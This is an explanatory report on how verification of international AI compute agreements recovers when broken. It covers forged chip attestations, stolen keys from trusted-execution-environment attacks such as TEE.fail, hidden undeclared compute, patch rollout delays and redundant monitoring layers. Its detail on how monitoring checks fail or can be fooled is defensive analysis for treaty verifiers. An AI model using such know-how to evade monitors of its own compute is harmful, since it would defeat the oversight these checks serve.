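# Recovering from a broken verification system: patching, revocation, replacement and renegotiation

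## What a verification break is and how its length is measured

A verification system lets one party to an agreement check that another party keeps to it. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count and seal nuclear material, and a company that rents a remote server can request cryptographic proof of what software the server is running. A verification break occurs when someone discovers or uses a way to make the system falsely report compliance, or to act without being detected.

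If the parties still want their agreement, they repair the verification system. Engineers may patch software, withdraw a key or replace hardware, and diplomats may negotiate new powers for the inspectors. Some repairs take days and others take years, and the inspected party has an opportunity to cheat until the repair is complete.

### Provers, verifiers and evidence

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls the party that tries to demonstrate its compliance the prover and the party that examines the evidence the verifier. Under a mutual agreement, each state is both. Some verification, such as satellite photography and intelligence collection, needs no help from the prover. These unilateral methods can show that a state has built a large data centre and the power supply for it. They show little about what the computers inside are calculating, so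 for that the verifier depends largely on evidence that the prover helps to produce.

An attestation is one form of such evidence. It is a signed statement by a device about its hardware and the software it is running. When the verifier requests one, the device computes a short fingerprint of its software, adds a random number the verifier has just sent, and signs the two together with a secret attestation key that it holds. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The verifier checks the signature with a matching public key and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. An attestation can be trusted only while nobody else has the secret key and the code that computes the fingerprint is sound.

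A sealed container relies on a similar inference. An inspector measures the contents once and closes the container with a seal that nobody should be able to open and restore without leaving a trace. At the next visit, the inspector quickly examines the seal and, if it is intact, concludes that the contents are unchanged. A visit gives more direct evidence, since the inspector can count chips or look behind a door, but only at the places and times that the agreement allows.

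A verification break takes a check below the standard that the parties thought they had, while the verifier goes on believing the check. A violation that slips past a check because of a known weakness is not a break. In early 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both governments knew this and were negotiating over how much of the weakness to accept. Open refusal is not a break either, because a verifier whom the prover turns away at the gate knows that it has learned nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues 2025) suggests that an agreement could treat such a refusal as presumptive evidence of a violation, on the model of nuclear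 non-proliferation.

### Three kinds of break

Forged evidence is the most familiar kind of verification break in computer security. The prover submits a fake attestation, seal or log that looks genuine. For instance, anyone who copies a device's attestation key can sign false statements that pass every test. According to *Summary*, a digest of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the security of current chips is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from obtaining a chip's key and faking its location. Forgery can also spread quickly, because thousands of devices of one model share a design, and a flaw in it may undermine the evidence from all of them.

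When some activity is hidden, the evidence the verifier receives is still true, but it doesn't show whether the rules are being followed. Ten thousand registered chips may all send accurate attestations while another thousand run in an undeclared building. Baker and colleagues therefore say the verifier must check both that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared uses might take place in a known data centre whose computing time the operator has not fully accounted for, in a hidden data centre, or across many small collections of chips. MIRI points out that closely monitoring large sites gives a cheat a reason to spread the work over small ones.

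The remaining kind of break is a gap in the inspectors' rights. The instruments work, and the inspectors may even suspect the right place, but the agreement does not entitle them to go there. The nuclear programme that Iraq hid before 1991 is an example. Engineers cannot patch this kind of break, so the parties have to reinterpret the existing rules or negotiate new ones.

One episode can combine several of these, so it helps to establish which are present before choosing a remedy. For example, issuing new keys does not help inspectors find a hidden building, and a right to enter buildings is of limited help against a forged signature on a chip that looks the same as its neighbours. Baker and colleagues propose some redundancy, with six largely independent layers of verification, so that a break in one need not defeat the others.

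### What engineers can change after manufacture

When the problem is forged evidence, the speed of repair depends heavily on which part of the device is at fault. Certificates, which are signed documents that tie a public key to a named owner or device, are the easiest part to replace because their issuer can produce new ones in moments. Revocation is slower because it means announcing that a key or certificate must no longer be trusted and then getting everyone who relies on it to act. Firmware, the low-level software stored on a device, comes next. The maker signs an update and the operator installs it, which often requires a restart. Microcode is an updatable layer inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions. An operator can load new microcode about as easily as new firmware, but in practice only the processor's maker can write it.

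Secret keys inside the device are harder to replace. The maker usually places a root secret in the chip at the factory, and some designs can derive fresh attestation keys from it after an update. If someone has copied the root secret, a new key derived from it may be no safer than the old one. The boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, is the hardest part to change because the factory builds it into the silicon and nobody can rewrite it. The parts that are harder to change are also the ones the others depend on. In a typical design, the boot ROM checks the signature on the firmware before the firmware runs, and the firmware checks whatever loads next. A fault in the boot ROM therefore makes all the code loaded after it suspect, and the remedy may be a new chip.

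All of these parts depend on the mathematical methods that make signatures hard to forge, and those methods came under some suspicion in December 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a joint statement by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cyber bodies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they had no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NSA's own advice was more urgent. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", and told operators to isolate and monitor any system they could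 not fix at once. This is a warning and not yet a break in attestation. But if a signature method did fail, every device that relied on it would need a new one, and a boot ROM built around the old method could not be changed to use it.

### The blind period

The blind period is the time from the day on which someone could first evade a check until the check works again on nearly all the equipment or sites it covers. It is the sum of four stages:

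blind period = time unnoticed + time to decide + time to make a fix + rollout time

The period in which a break goes unnoticed ends when someone who will act on the flaw learns of it. The start of that period is often uncertain, because a researcher who reports a flaw today cannot say whether the prover found it a year ago. A cautious verifier therefore counts from the day it first relied on the faulty equipment.

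The time to decide runs from that point until those responsible choose a repair. Inside one company, this may take days. Between rival states, it includes the time needed to agree that the break is real, and both sides have reasons to argue about that in bad faith. A prover that has been cheating has reason to deny the break. Conversely, Daley warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can present every hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

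The time to make a fix ends with the first usable version, whether that is a tested update, a redesigned chip or a treaty text ready for signature. Rollout time then lasts until nearly all the affected equipment or states have it. Each stage begins when the previous one ends, so adding up the stages counts no day twice. Engineers who start work before the decision shorten the time to make a fix.

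Suppose an agreement covers 100,000 AI chips that each send the verifier a daily attestation. On day 0, every chip receives a firmware update with a bug that makes it possible to forge these attestations.

| Stage | Ends when | On day | Length in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time unnoticed | a researcher reports the mistake | 210 | 210 |
| Time to decide | the parties agree to a new update | 240 | 30 |
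| Time to make a fix | the maker releases the update | 300 | 60 |
| Rollout time | 99% of the chips run it | 390 | 90 |

The maker can truthfully announce that it released a fix 90 days after the report, but what matters to the verifier is the whole blind period of 390 days. Halving the time taken to make the fix would shorten that period by 30 days, or about 8%, while halving the time the mistake went unnoticed would shorten it by 105 days. If the mistake were in the boot ROM and replacing the chips took three years, the blind period would be 1,395 days, even if the new chips were ready as soon as the update would have been.

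Whether 390 days is too long depends on how quickly someone can carry out the prohibited activity. If a prohibited training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) takes 100 days, someone could finish three in a row during the blind period. If the researcher had reported the mistake on day 0, the other stages would still have taken 180 days, long enough for one run. Finishing a run undetected matters because, as Daley puts it, a regime that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information and not a warning.

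It seems better to define "nearly all" by what the unrepaired machines could do together than by a fixed percentage. In the example, 1,000 chips, or 1% of the fleet, still lack the update on day 390. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so by that definition the remainder is probably too small to worry about. In a fleet of a million chips, the same 1% would be 10,000, and a prover intent on cheating would choose which 10,000 to update last.

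### Trust from now on, and the record of the past

On day 390 the verifier in the example can start to trust new attestations. Most of the old ones may well be true, but the verifier cannot tell which are forged, so they no longer count as evidence.

Finding out what happened in those 390 days is a separate task that relies on other evidence, such as electricity records, chip inventories and what staff remember. The blind-period sum excludes this task because it can continue long after the check is working again and may never produce a firm answer. The verifier still cannot ignore the gap, because a model trained during it will still exist after the firmware is updated.

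### What an AI agreement would check

MIRI divides verification into three questions: where the AI chips are, what they are computing, and what the resulting models can do. To check location, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, which MIRI thinks they could begin almost immediately. Alternatively, the chips could exchange signals with several servers, and the delays would show roughly where the chips are. To check computation, operators could keep logs of what their chips do, and the verifier could rerun a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, or compare the logs with the site's power draw and network traffic.

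How much of this a treaty needs depends on its terms. Daley considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above an agreed amount of computation. A joint secretariat would compare tamper-evident records with chip inventories and ask for access when they did not match. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, want a coalition led by the same two countries to limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous AI research. Verification is a key part of their plan because the parties do not trust each other.

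The technical means for either are immature. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified if states adopted them today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research has advanced substantially, a cheat could probably get around both the security features in chips and the monitoring devices attached to them; methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, need less preparation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

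As far as the public record shows, no agreement between states in force in early December 2026 gives anyone a binding right to check another state's AI chips or computations. A binding treaty would not guarantee such a right, since the Biological Weapons Convention, as Daley notes, still has no standing verification regime. The United States and China have only talks. Berkowitz's (2026) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* reported in September that the two would begin a dialogue by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described, which do not include inspection: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing, keeping human judgment in control and alerting each other to serious incidents.

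In November President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when they would be negotiated. Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

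The nearest thing to a checking arrangement is a voluntary domestic accord between Trump and six AI firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The firms will choose and pay the auditors, and the accord places no obligation on any other country.

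## Finding out what failed and what to rely on meanwhile

Once someone reports a verification break, the parties have to work out what to repair and decide which evidence to use until the repair is finished. Five questions, taken in order, settle most of this:

1. Which layer of the technology failed?
2. Can anyone change that layer on machines already in use?
3. Could someone have copied secret keys?
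4. Can the verifier tell forged evidence from genuine evidence?
5. Does the maker accept the flaw as its own to fix?

Each answer narrows the remaining choices. A patch helps only if the failed layer can be updated. Even then, a forger who has already copied a key can keep using it until someone revokes it. If the verifier cannot tell forgeries from genuine evidence, it has to stop relying on every machine of the affected model, including those of honest operators. If the maker does not consider the flaw its responsibility, the parties must find a remedy without its help.

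The verifier can act before it has all five answers. Until it knows otherwise, the safe assumption is that someone has copied keys and that forgeries look genuine.

### Matching the failed layer to a remedy

Baker and colleagues divide the technology beneath a verification mechanism into layers. The verifier's own application is at the top, above the operating system and the hypervisor, which is the program that keeps several virtual machines on one server apart. Firmware lies below these, and hardware is at the bottom. They list these remedies:

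| Failed layer | Remedies | Can engineers change it in the field? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's application, operating system, hypervisor | Patch the software or firmware; revoke keys where that applies | Yes |
| Firmware | Any remedy from the row above or the row below | Usually, but not the boot ROM |
| Hardware | Use verification methods that do not depend on the hardware; stop using the vulnerable hardware; revoke keys where that applies | No |

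The remedies in the last row are all ways of doing without the hardware rather than repairing it. Baker and colleagues mark the switch to other verification methods as challenging.

It can be hard to tell which row applies. Software is likely to have flaws because there is so much of it. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues think verification could use something much smaller, since some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. Firmware is harder to diagnose because it takes part in measuring itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. To rule that out, inspectors may have to scan the memory that holds the first code to load.

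To examine hardware, inspectors would take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer and use an electron microscope to compare them with the maker's disclosed design. This destroys the chips. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, although laboratories could work on many copies at once if someone paid for the equipment. Baker and colleagues think such scanning may reveal even subtle tampering. Cankaya (2026) is much more doubtful in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper. He cites a demonstration in which researchers altered a chip without changing its layout, which made the change nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. If he is right, a verifier may learn that some hardware is untrustworthy without ever learning why, and should be ready to choose a remedy anyway.

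### The attacks of 2025

Three attacks on trusted execution environments show how the questions apply in practice. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the aim is to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, so that a customer can use a cloud provider's computer without letting the provider see the work. The protected area can also sign an attestation that it ran the customer's code. Intel sells two versions for servers, SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one, SEV-SNP.

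In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that let someone with physical access to a server get at data the processor should have protected. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the problem to the current type, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that it affected nearly all the server versions then on sale. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000.

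The weakness was in the hardware that encrypts the server's memory, but it also undermined evidence from other chips. Nvidia's protected mode for AI chips depends on the protected area of the server's main processor, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that stolen keys let an attacker run AI workloads without any protection. Chuang and colleagues also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. An AI verifier that examined only the AI chip would therefore have missed the weakness.

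**Can anyone change the failed part in the field?** Intel indicated to the researchers that new microcode could not update the memory encryption. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual concludes that the vulnerability lasts as long as the hardware does. Intel says that an optional integrity mode on two newer generations of its server processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. However, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both generations among those to which researchers extended the later attack.

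Someone could have copied attestation keys, since Chuang and colleagues used the TEE.fail attack to extract them from machines that Intel's checking system rated as fully up to date. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. That is reassuring for most customers, but less so for a treaty verifier, who would have trouble finding such evidence if it existed.

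A verifier cannot tell a forged attestation from a real one by the attestation alone. Keysight (2025), whose security laboratory reviewed the two earlier attacks, notes that each SGX machine has its own key, so a single leak compromises the identity of only one processor. But a verifier cannot know whether somebody has copied the key that signed an attestation. According to the Ritual engineer, the TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical software measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. A verifier that compared the measurements with its list of approved software would have rejected that forgery, but a forger could just as easily copy an approved measurement.

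Intel and AMD did not accept the flaws behind these attacks. Intel said that it would not issue a CVE, the public catalogue number that normally identifies a vulnerability, for the two earlier attacks, and that TEE.fail did not change its position. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it would release no mitigations for Battering RAM, and said the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia's position is less clear. CyberInsider wrote that all three companies had acknowledged the findings and were reportedly evaluating mitigations and changes to their threat models, but SecurityWeek mentions advisories only from Intel and AMD.

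### Why the makers exclude physical access

Intel and AMD both replied that these attacks fell outside their threat models, which state which attackers their products are meant to resist. Intel pointed to its 2021 paper, which said that its memory encryption gave limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against that person altering or replaying data.

There was an engineering reason for this. The earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only a small amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues describe the move to weaker encryption as a step back that Intel took to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Server processors also normally sit in guarded buildings, so their makers left physical security to the operator.

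Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat these protected areas are supposed to address. Intel's publicity has also been somewhat inconsistent, since an Intel blog post by Kodalapura lists "simple physical attack protection" among the objectives of TDX.

Whether the exclusion is reasonable seems to depend on who owns the building. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company also gets the company's armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. The Ritual engineer points out that an outsider would need to get equipment in and out past all of this, probably with several people's help. In an AI agreement, though, the prover owns the machines and employs the guards, so the makers offer the least protection against the party that the verifier wants to check. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that let anyone join with a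 machine kept anywhere, as long as it passes attestation.

The exclusion also affects how a verifier learns of a problem. Intel's ratings show customers whether a machine has the latest patches, so if Intel issues no patch for a flaw, a vulnerable machine can keep its top rating indefinitely.

### What changed in 2026

Neither company has dropped the exclusion. According to a technical paper that Intel (2026) revised in April, its memory protection offers partial secrecy against physical attacks, partial protection against altered data and no protection against replayed data, even in the stronger integrity mode. Intel suggests that programmers can add random values to the data they store, which improves secrecy but uses more memory. The Hacker News had described such software countermeasures as likely to be expensive.

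AMD was more flexible about a separate flaw that also requires physical access to exploit. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, says that the attack falls outside the company's threat model but that AMD decided to supply fixes anyway as an extra layer of defence. The flaw was in firmware, so AMD could fix it with an update, and it released the fixes between November 2025 and April 2026, before announcing the flaw. The episode suggests that makers partly choose what they declare in scope, and that an agreement could ask them to patch physical-access flaws wherever a patch is possible, although this would not have helped with TEE.fail.

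Makers can also leave a problem for software authors to fix. In April 2026, researchers reported that a malicious cloud operator could infer sensitive data by observing how protected programs used shared parts of the processor. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) said that software authors could prevent this by following its security guidance, and AMD's *TDXRay* called the techniques known, documented and out of scope. There may then be no central patch, and the verifier has to ask whether the author of each affected program has addressed the problem.

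The most relevant new design is Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement. It lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, which a customer can check alongside the attestation. Resetting the processor changes its identifier and invalidates old endorsements, which would help after a suspected key theft. The Ritual engineer calls it the most important near-term development, but notes that it is optional and that Intel had not yet released the tools. Meanwhile, some blockchain projects have begun to check that a machine is in a known cloud facility, or to accept only listed processors.

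These measures let a customer check who has custody of a machine. For a treaty verifier, the problem is that the prover has custody, which the verifier already knows. An endorsement would be useful if it came from someone the verifier trusted, such as a joint team guarding the building. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on an AI verification workshop, recommends another approach, which is to use enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least detect and record them.

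### Suspending reliance and restricting machines

While the repair is under way, the verifier should first stop relying on the broken evidence. Someone has to change the checking software's rules, because until then it will keep accepting valid signatures. According to a history compiled by Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable machines in 2022 still had a "trusted" status months after researchers disclosed their flaws. A verifier should therefore control its own list of acceptable machines, so that it can change the list the day a flaw is reported, whatever the manufacturer decides.

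The verifier could exempt some keys from the suspension. If both sides have guarded certain machines since before the flaw became usable, the keys on those machines are probably still safe, and the verifier could keep a short list of them. It also makes sense to keep collecting the suspended attestations. They no longer prove anything by themselves, but they commit the prover to a detailed account of what it ran. If electricity records later contradict that account, the verifier will have a record of the false statement.

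The next step is to limit what the affected machines can do. Baker and colleagues list not using vulnerable hardware as a remedy, and an agreement could also include milder restrictions. The parties could cap the number of affected chips that an operator connects in one cluster, so that no cluster is big enough for a prohibited training run. They could also move the machines to a jointly guarded site, or allow only work that the verifier can rerun elsewhere. A cap depends on the verifier's ability to check the wiring, and chips in separate clusters might still cooperate over ordinary network links.

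Switching the machines off is the most secure option and the easiest to check, since inspectors can disconnect and seal the power supply. It is also the most expensive, and an operator losing income every day has a strong reason to repair the machines quickly. But a rival could use a shutdown rule to slow its competitor down by announcing a break that may not be real. An agreement could limit this by requiring a demonstration on a test machine, in front of experts from both sides, before any shutdown of more than a few days.

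### How independent the six layers are

Suspending one kind of evidence is tolerable only if other evidence is available. Baker and colleagues propose six layers for this purpose. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own.

Three of the layers are technical. Security features in the AI chips would log what the chips do. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, would record the data passing between chips. Analogue sensors, such as power meters, would show how much computing took place, so the verifier could compare this with the work the prover declared. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

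Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the technical mechanisms share security challenges. The table covers what would happen if the AI chips had a serious design flaw, or if someone compromised a supplier of parts for both the chips and the monitoring devices.

| Layer | Flaw in the AI chip's design | Compromised common supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Fails | Fails |
| Network taps | Recording works; analysis may fail | May fail |
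| Analogue sensors | Measurement works; analysis may fail | May fail |
| Whistleblower programmes | Works | Works |
| Staff interviews | Works | Works |
| National intelligence | Works | Works |

The methods in the middle column are less dependable than they first appear. Taps and sensors produce raw data, which someone has to check against the declared work. Baker and colleagues expect this to need a separate trusted cluster of computers. If that cluster used the same model of AI chip as the prover, which would make the results easier to compare, it would have the same flaw. The analysis must also keep the prover's data secret. If it relied on a trusted execution environment for this, an attack like TEE.fail could expose the data and give the prover good reason to halt the audits.

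The verifier also relies on the chip's designer to report how much computing the chip can do, which it needs to know to convert the sensors' power readings into amounts of computing. A dishonest designer might understate the chip's performance, leaving spare capacity that the verifier wouldn't count. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones for a rough check, or scanning the new chips for a precise one.

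A supplier common to all three technical layers could defeat them all at once. The best protection is to buy the monitoring equipment from a different supplier. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can choose suppliers it trusts for its own devices, and can run the same calculation on devices from different suppliers and compare the results. The verifier cannot choose who supplies the prover's chips. A practical measure of redundancy is therefore the number of unrelated suppliers whose hardware produces the evidence, which may be smaller than the number of layers.

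Whistleblowing and interviews, the layers that rely on people, would survive either technical failure, but both work less well when only a few loyal people know about the violation. A technical break could make that more likely, because a prover that can forge attestations automatically may need fewer accomplices than one that has to falsify records by hand. The remaining staff might also give the verifier a good idea of whether something is wrong but not of how many chips are involved.

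Most of the value of redundancy depends on what the parties installed before the break. After a flaw in the AI chips, a verifier with all six layers would lose one and have to re-examine two, while a verifier that had installed only on-chip checks would have only people to rely on.

### A retrofit for existing data centres

Cankaya's working paper proposes a technical layer that does not depend on the AI chips' keys. He recommends that researchers stop trying to build advanced processors that two rival states could both trust. He notes that nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his design, each side trusts only its own computers, and the two sides' computers check each other.

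Taps on the cables between the AI servers and the outside world would compute hashes, or short fingerprints, of all the traffic. The verifier would receive the hashes and the prover would keep the traffic. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random and ask for the matching data. The prover would feed the data into a sealed-off computing area inside its own building. There, each side's computers would separately rerun the declared work and release a result only if their outputs matched. If the prover could not produce data that matched a hash, it would fail the check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the recording method in more detail.

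Both sides would still need to inspect the parts that direct the data, such as the splitters that divide the light in an optical fibre. These parts contain no computer logic, so they are much easier to inspect than a processor.

The verifier could rerun a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If it checked 1% and the prover had hidden 300 prohibited jobs among the records, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that rerunning a prohibited job would always expose it.

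*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, develops a related idea in which the verifier would test how well the declared computation predicts the data leaving the servers. A better prediction would leave less room to send out results from undeclared work.

Cankaya wants a system that the parties could build from available components and install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre costs. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside the data centre would probably have to be installed in phases.

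These are design targets, and the paper is a draft that includes a request for experts to find mistakes. It is still unclear whether operators can account for all the traffic leaving a server, much of which has nothing to do with AI. The system also needs physical security from the start, with guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that no cable bypasses the taps. An attacker could practise in secret on a replica. The parties must also decide what a failed check means, since a mismatch might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. If they treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they excused every fault, a cheat could pass off violations as errors. Cankaya therefore wants them to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

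Timing determines how much such a retrofit could help. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, a researcher reported the flaw on day 210 and the maker released an update on day 300. If crews started installing taps on day 210 and took 90 days, they would finish just as the update came out, and the taps would cover only the 90-day rollout. In the boot ROM version, the same taps would cover 1,095 of the 1,395 days. Installing them before any break would cover the first 210 days as well.

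## Patching microcode, firmware and software libraries

When the flaw is in microcode, firmware or software that can be updated, a patch is usually the cheapest and fastest repair. Someone first reports the flaw privately, and the maker and its partners keep it secret under a temporary embargo. Engineers then write and test a fix, distributors pass it on, and operators install it. Finally, each machine provides proof that the fix is installed. A flaw in the boot ROM cannot be patched, so the chips must be replaced.

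An ordinary company can stop after installation because it knows what it has put on its own servers, but a verifier doesn't know what a prover has installed. A prover that has been exploiting a flaw would want to keep the flaw, and could report the update as installed while leaving a few thousand machines unpatched. Without proof, the verifier has to treat every machine as possibly unrepaired. Verification has therefore recovered only when the last step, proving that the update is installed, is complete.

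### From a private report to an installed update

Intel's *Ongoing Product Assurance* describes how the company handles a reported flaw. Its staff first assess the flaw, then disclose it under a non-disclosure agreement to the partners whose help they need. They publish an advisory only afterwards, which gives partners time to prepare before attackers can study it.

Downfall, a flaw that exposed protected data on many Intel processors, was under embargo for nearly twelve months before it was announced in August 2023. During an embargo, the maker, the researchers and some partners know that a check is unsound, while a verifier outside that group still trusts it. To stop relying on the check promptly, a treaty verifier would have to be among the partners told early, which rival governments may not readily accept.

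Operating system vendors, cloud providers, independent firmware vendors, equipment manufacturers and systems integrators then release validated updates to their own customers (Intel, 2023). The operating system can load the new microcode onto the processor, or the circuit board's maker can include it in an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. The BIOS route is slower because a bad update can damage the board, so each board maker has to test the update on each product.

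In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured how long manufacturers took to deliver microcode fixes through BIOS updates. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched the files for microcode that fixed six well-known flaws in SGX, Intel's older protected environment. About 5,300 of the roughly 173,000 microcode updates they found were the first to fix one of these flaws on a particular product. The typical HP product got its fix 25 days after the flaw became public, and the typical Lenovo product got its fix after 125 days. The median across the manufacturers was 52 days.

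These figures are probably too favourable, since they leave out products that never received a fix. They also record when an update became available, not when anyone installed it. Van Schaik and colleagues could not measure installation from outside, but they suspect many machines stayed vulnerable because owners have to install BIOS updates by hand.

Vendors patch ordinary software faster. An earlier study found that 78.8% of catalogued flaws had a fix by the day of disclosure. Microsoft released Windows updates within a week for half of the six SGX flaws, and the slowest took 83 days. A large data-centre operator, with professional staff and thousands of identical servers, could presumably install a BIOS update much sooner than a home user, but it would still have to wait for the board maker to release one.

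### How a machine proves that it has the patch

The simplest evidence that a patch is installed is a version number, if the operator cannot fake it. Intel gives each security-relevant component a security version number and can raise it when an update fixes a flaw. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by the Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel, explains that the processor compares the number on new microcode with that of the microcode already loaded, and rejects a lower one. This is a form of rollback protection, which stops a device from returning to an older, vulnerable version of its software.

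AI chips can also be protected from running old, flawed firmware. In *Part II*, a study of hardware for verifying AI agreements, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe two mechanisms that work together. Secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, but the old version passes this check because the manufacturer signed it too. Rollback protection therefore checks the firmware's version number against a value in secure memory. They add that an accelerator typically contains several components with their own firmware, often from different manufacturers, so one version number may not be enough to describe the accelerator's firmware.

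Refusing older microcode does not fully protect an Intel processor, because the processor loses its microcode update at shutdown and must reload it at the next start. An operator might therefore restart with an old BIOS to return to the old microcode. The attestation key would reveal this, because the processor derives its keys partly from the version number. Van Schaik and colleagues explain that in the older form of SGX attestation, a processor can derive keys for its current version and lower ones, but not for higher ones. A machine that goes back to the old microcode can no longer sign as a patched machine.

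Intel's trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, including the processor, its microcode and some of Intel's own software. In a TCB recovery, Intel fixes a flaw in this base, issues new certificates for its attestation keys and signs new reference data. Fortanix's *Act Now Recent Security Changes to Intel Remote Attestation* describes this data as a summary of the available security updates and the versions that Intel considers insecure. The verifier compares each machine's attestation with the data and rejects machines that are out of date.

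Microcode loaded by the operating system used to arrive too late to count. The processor had already derived its keys when the computer started, so a machine could have the fix and still report itself as out of date. Intel has since added ways to update some components while a server is running. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* sets out what each kind of repair requires:

| What Intel has changed | What the operator must do before attestation shows the fix |
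|---|---|
| The TDX module, which manages protected virtual machines | Load the new module while the server runs, if the hypervisor supports this; otherwise restart |
| SGX microcode that the operating system can load | Load it, close all protected programs and update the recorded version; if the system cannot do this, restart |
| Microcode that only the BIOS can load | Install a BIOS update from the computer's maker |
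| Signed start-up code | Install a BIOS update and restart from a full power-off |

The difference affects rollout time. On recent server processors, the February 2026 recovery round needed only a new TDX module, while the August 2025 round required a BIOS update on many of the same processors. An AI chip designer who expects a verification feature to need frequent repairs would do well to put it in a part that operators can replace without a BIOS update.

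### The year of grace

The proof is useful only if the verifier requests the latest reference data. Intel publishes new data on the day it discloses a flaw, but a verifier receives it then only if it uses the "early" setting. The default setting, "standard", switches to that data twelve months later, which is 10 February 2027 for the flaws disclosed on 10 February 2026. A verifier that uses the default in December 2026 will therefore still rate a machine as up to date if it has the August 2025 fixes but none of the February 2026 ones.

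Intel gives a commercial reason for this allowance. If every unpatched machine became "out of date" at once, a service might have to turn away a large percentage of its users. The allowance has grown since 2023, when Intel's guidance put it at typically 30 days. An AI agreement could also allow operators some time, but twelve months is long enough for three of the 100-day training runs in the earlier example. The parties should therefore choose the period themselves and limit what unpatched machines may do in the meantime.

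A fully patched processor may still be at risk if its owner has switched on hyper-threading, which lets two tasks share a processor core. Intel reports this as a separate status for certain flaws. A top rating also doesn't cover flaws that software developers have to fix, so the verifier needs its own list of repaired programs.

Intel stops assessing a processor for flaws once it passes the end of its servicing lifetime, and from the next recovery round the processor can no longer get a positive result from the reference data. If a treaty relied on this service, part of the declared fleet could become unverifiable on a date Intel chose, even if nobody had violated the treaty or compromised the hardware.

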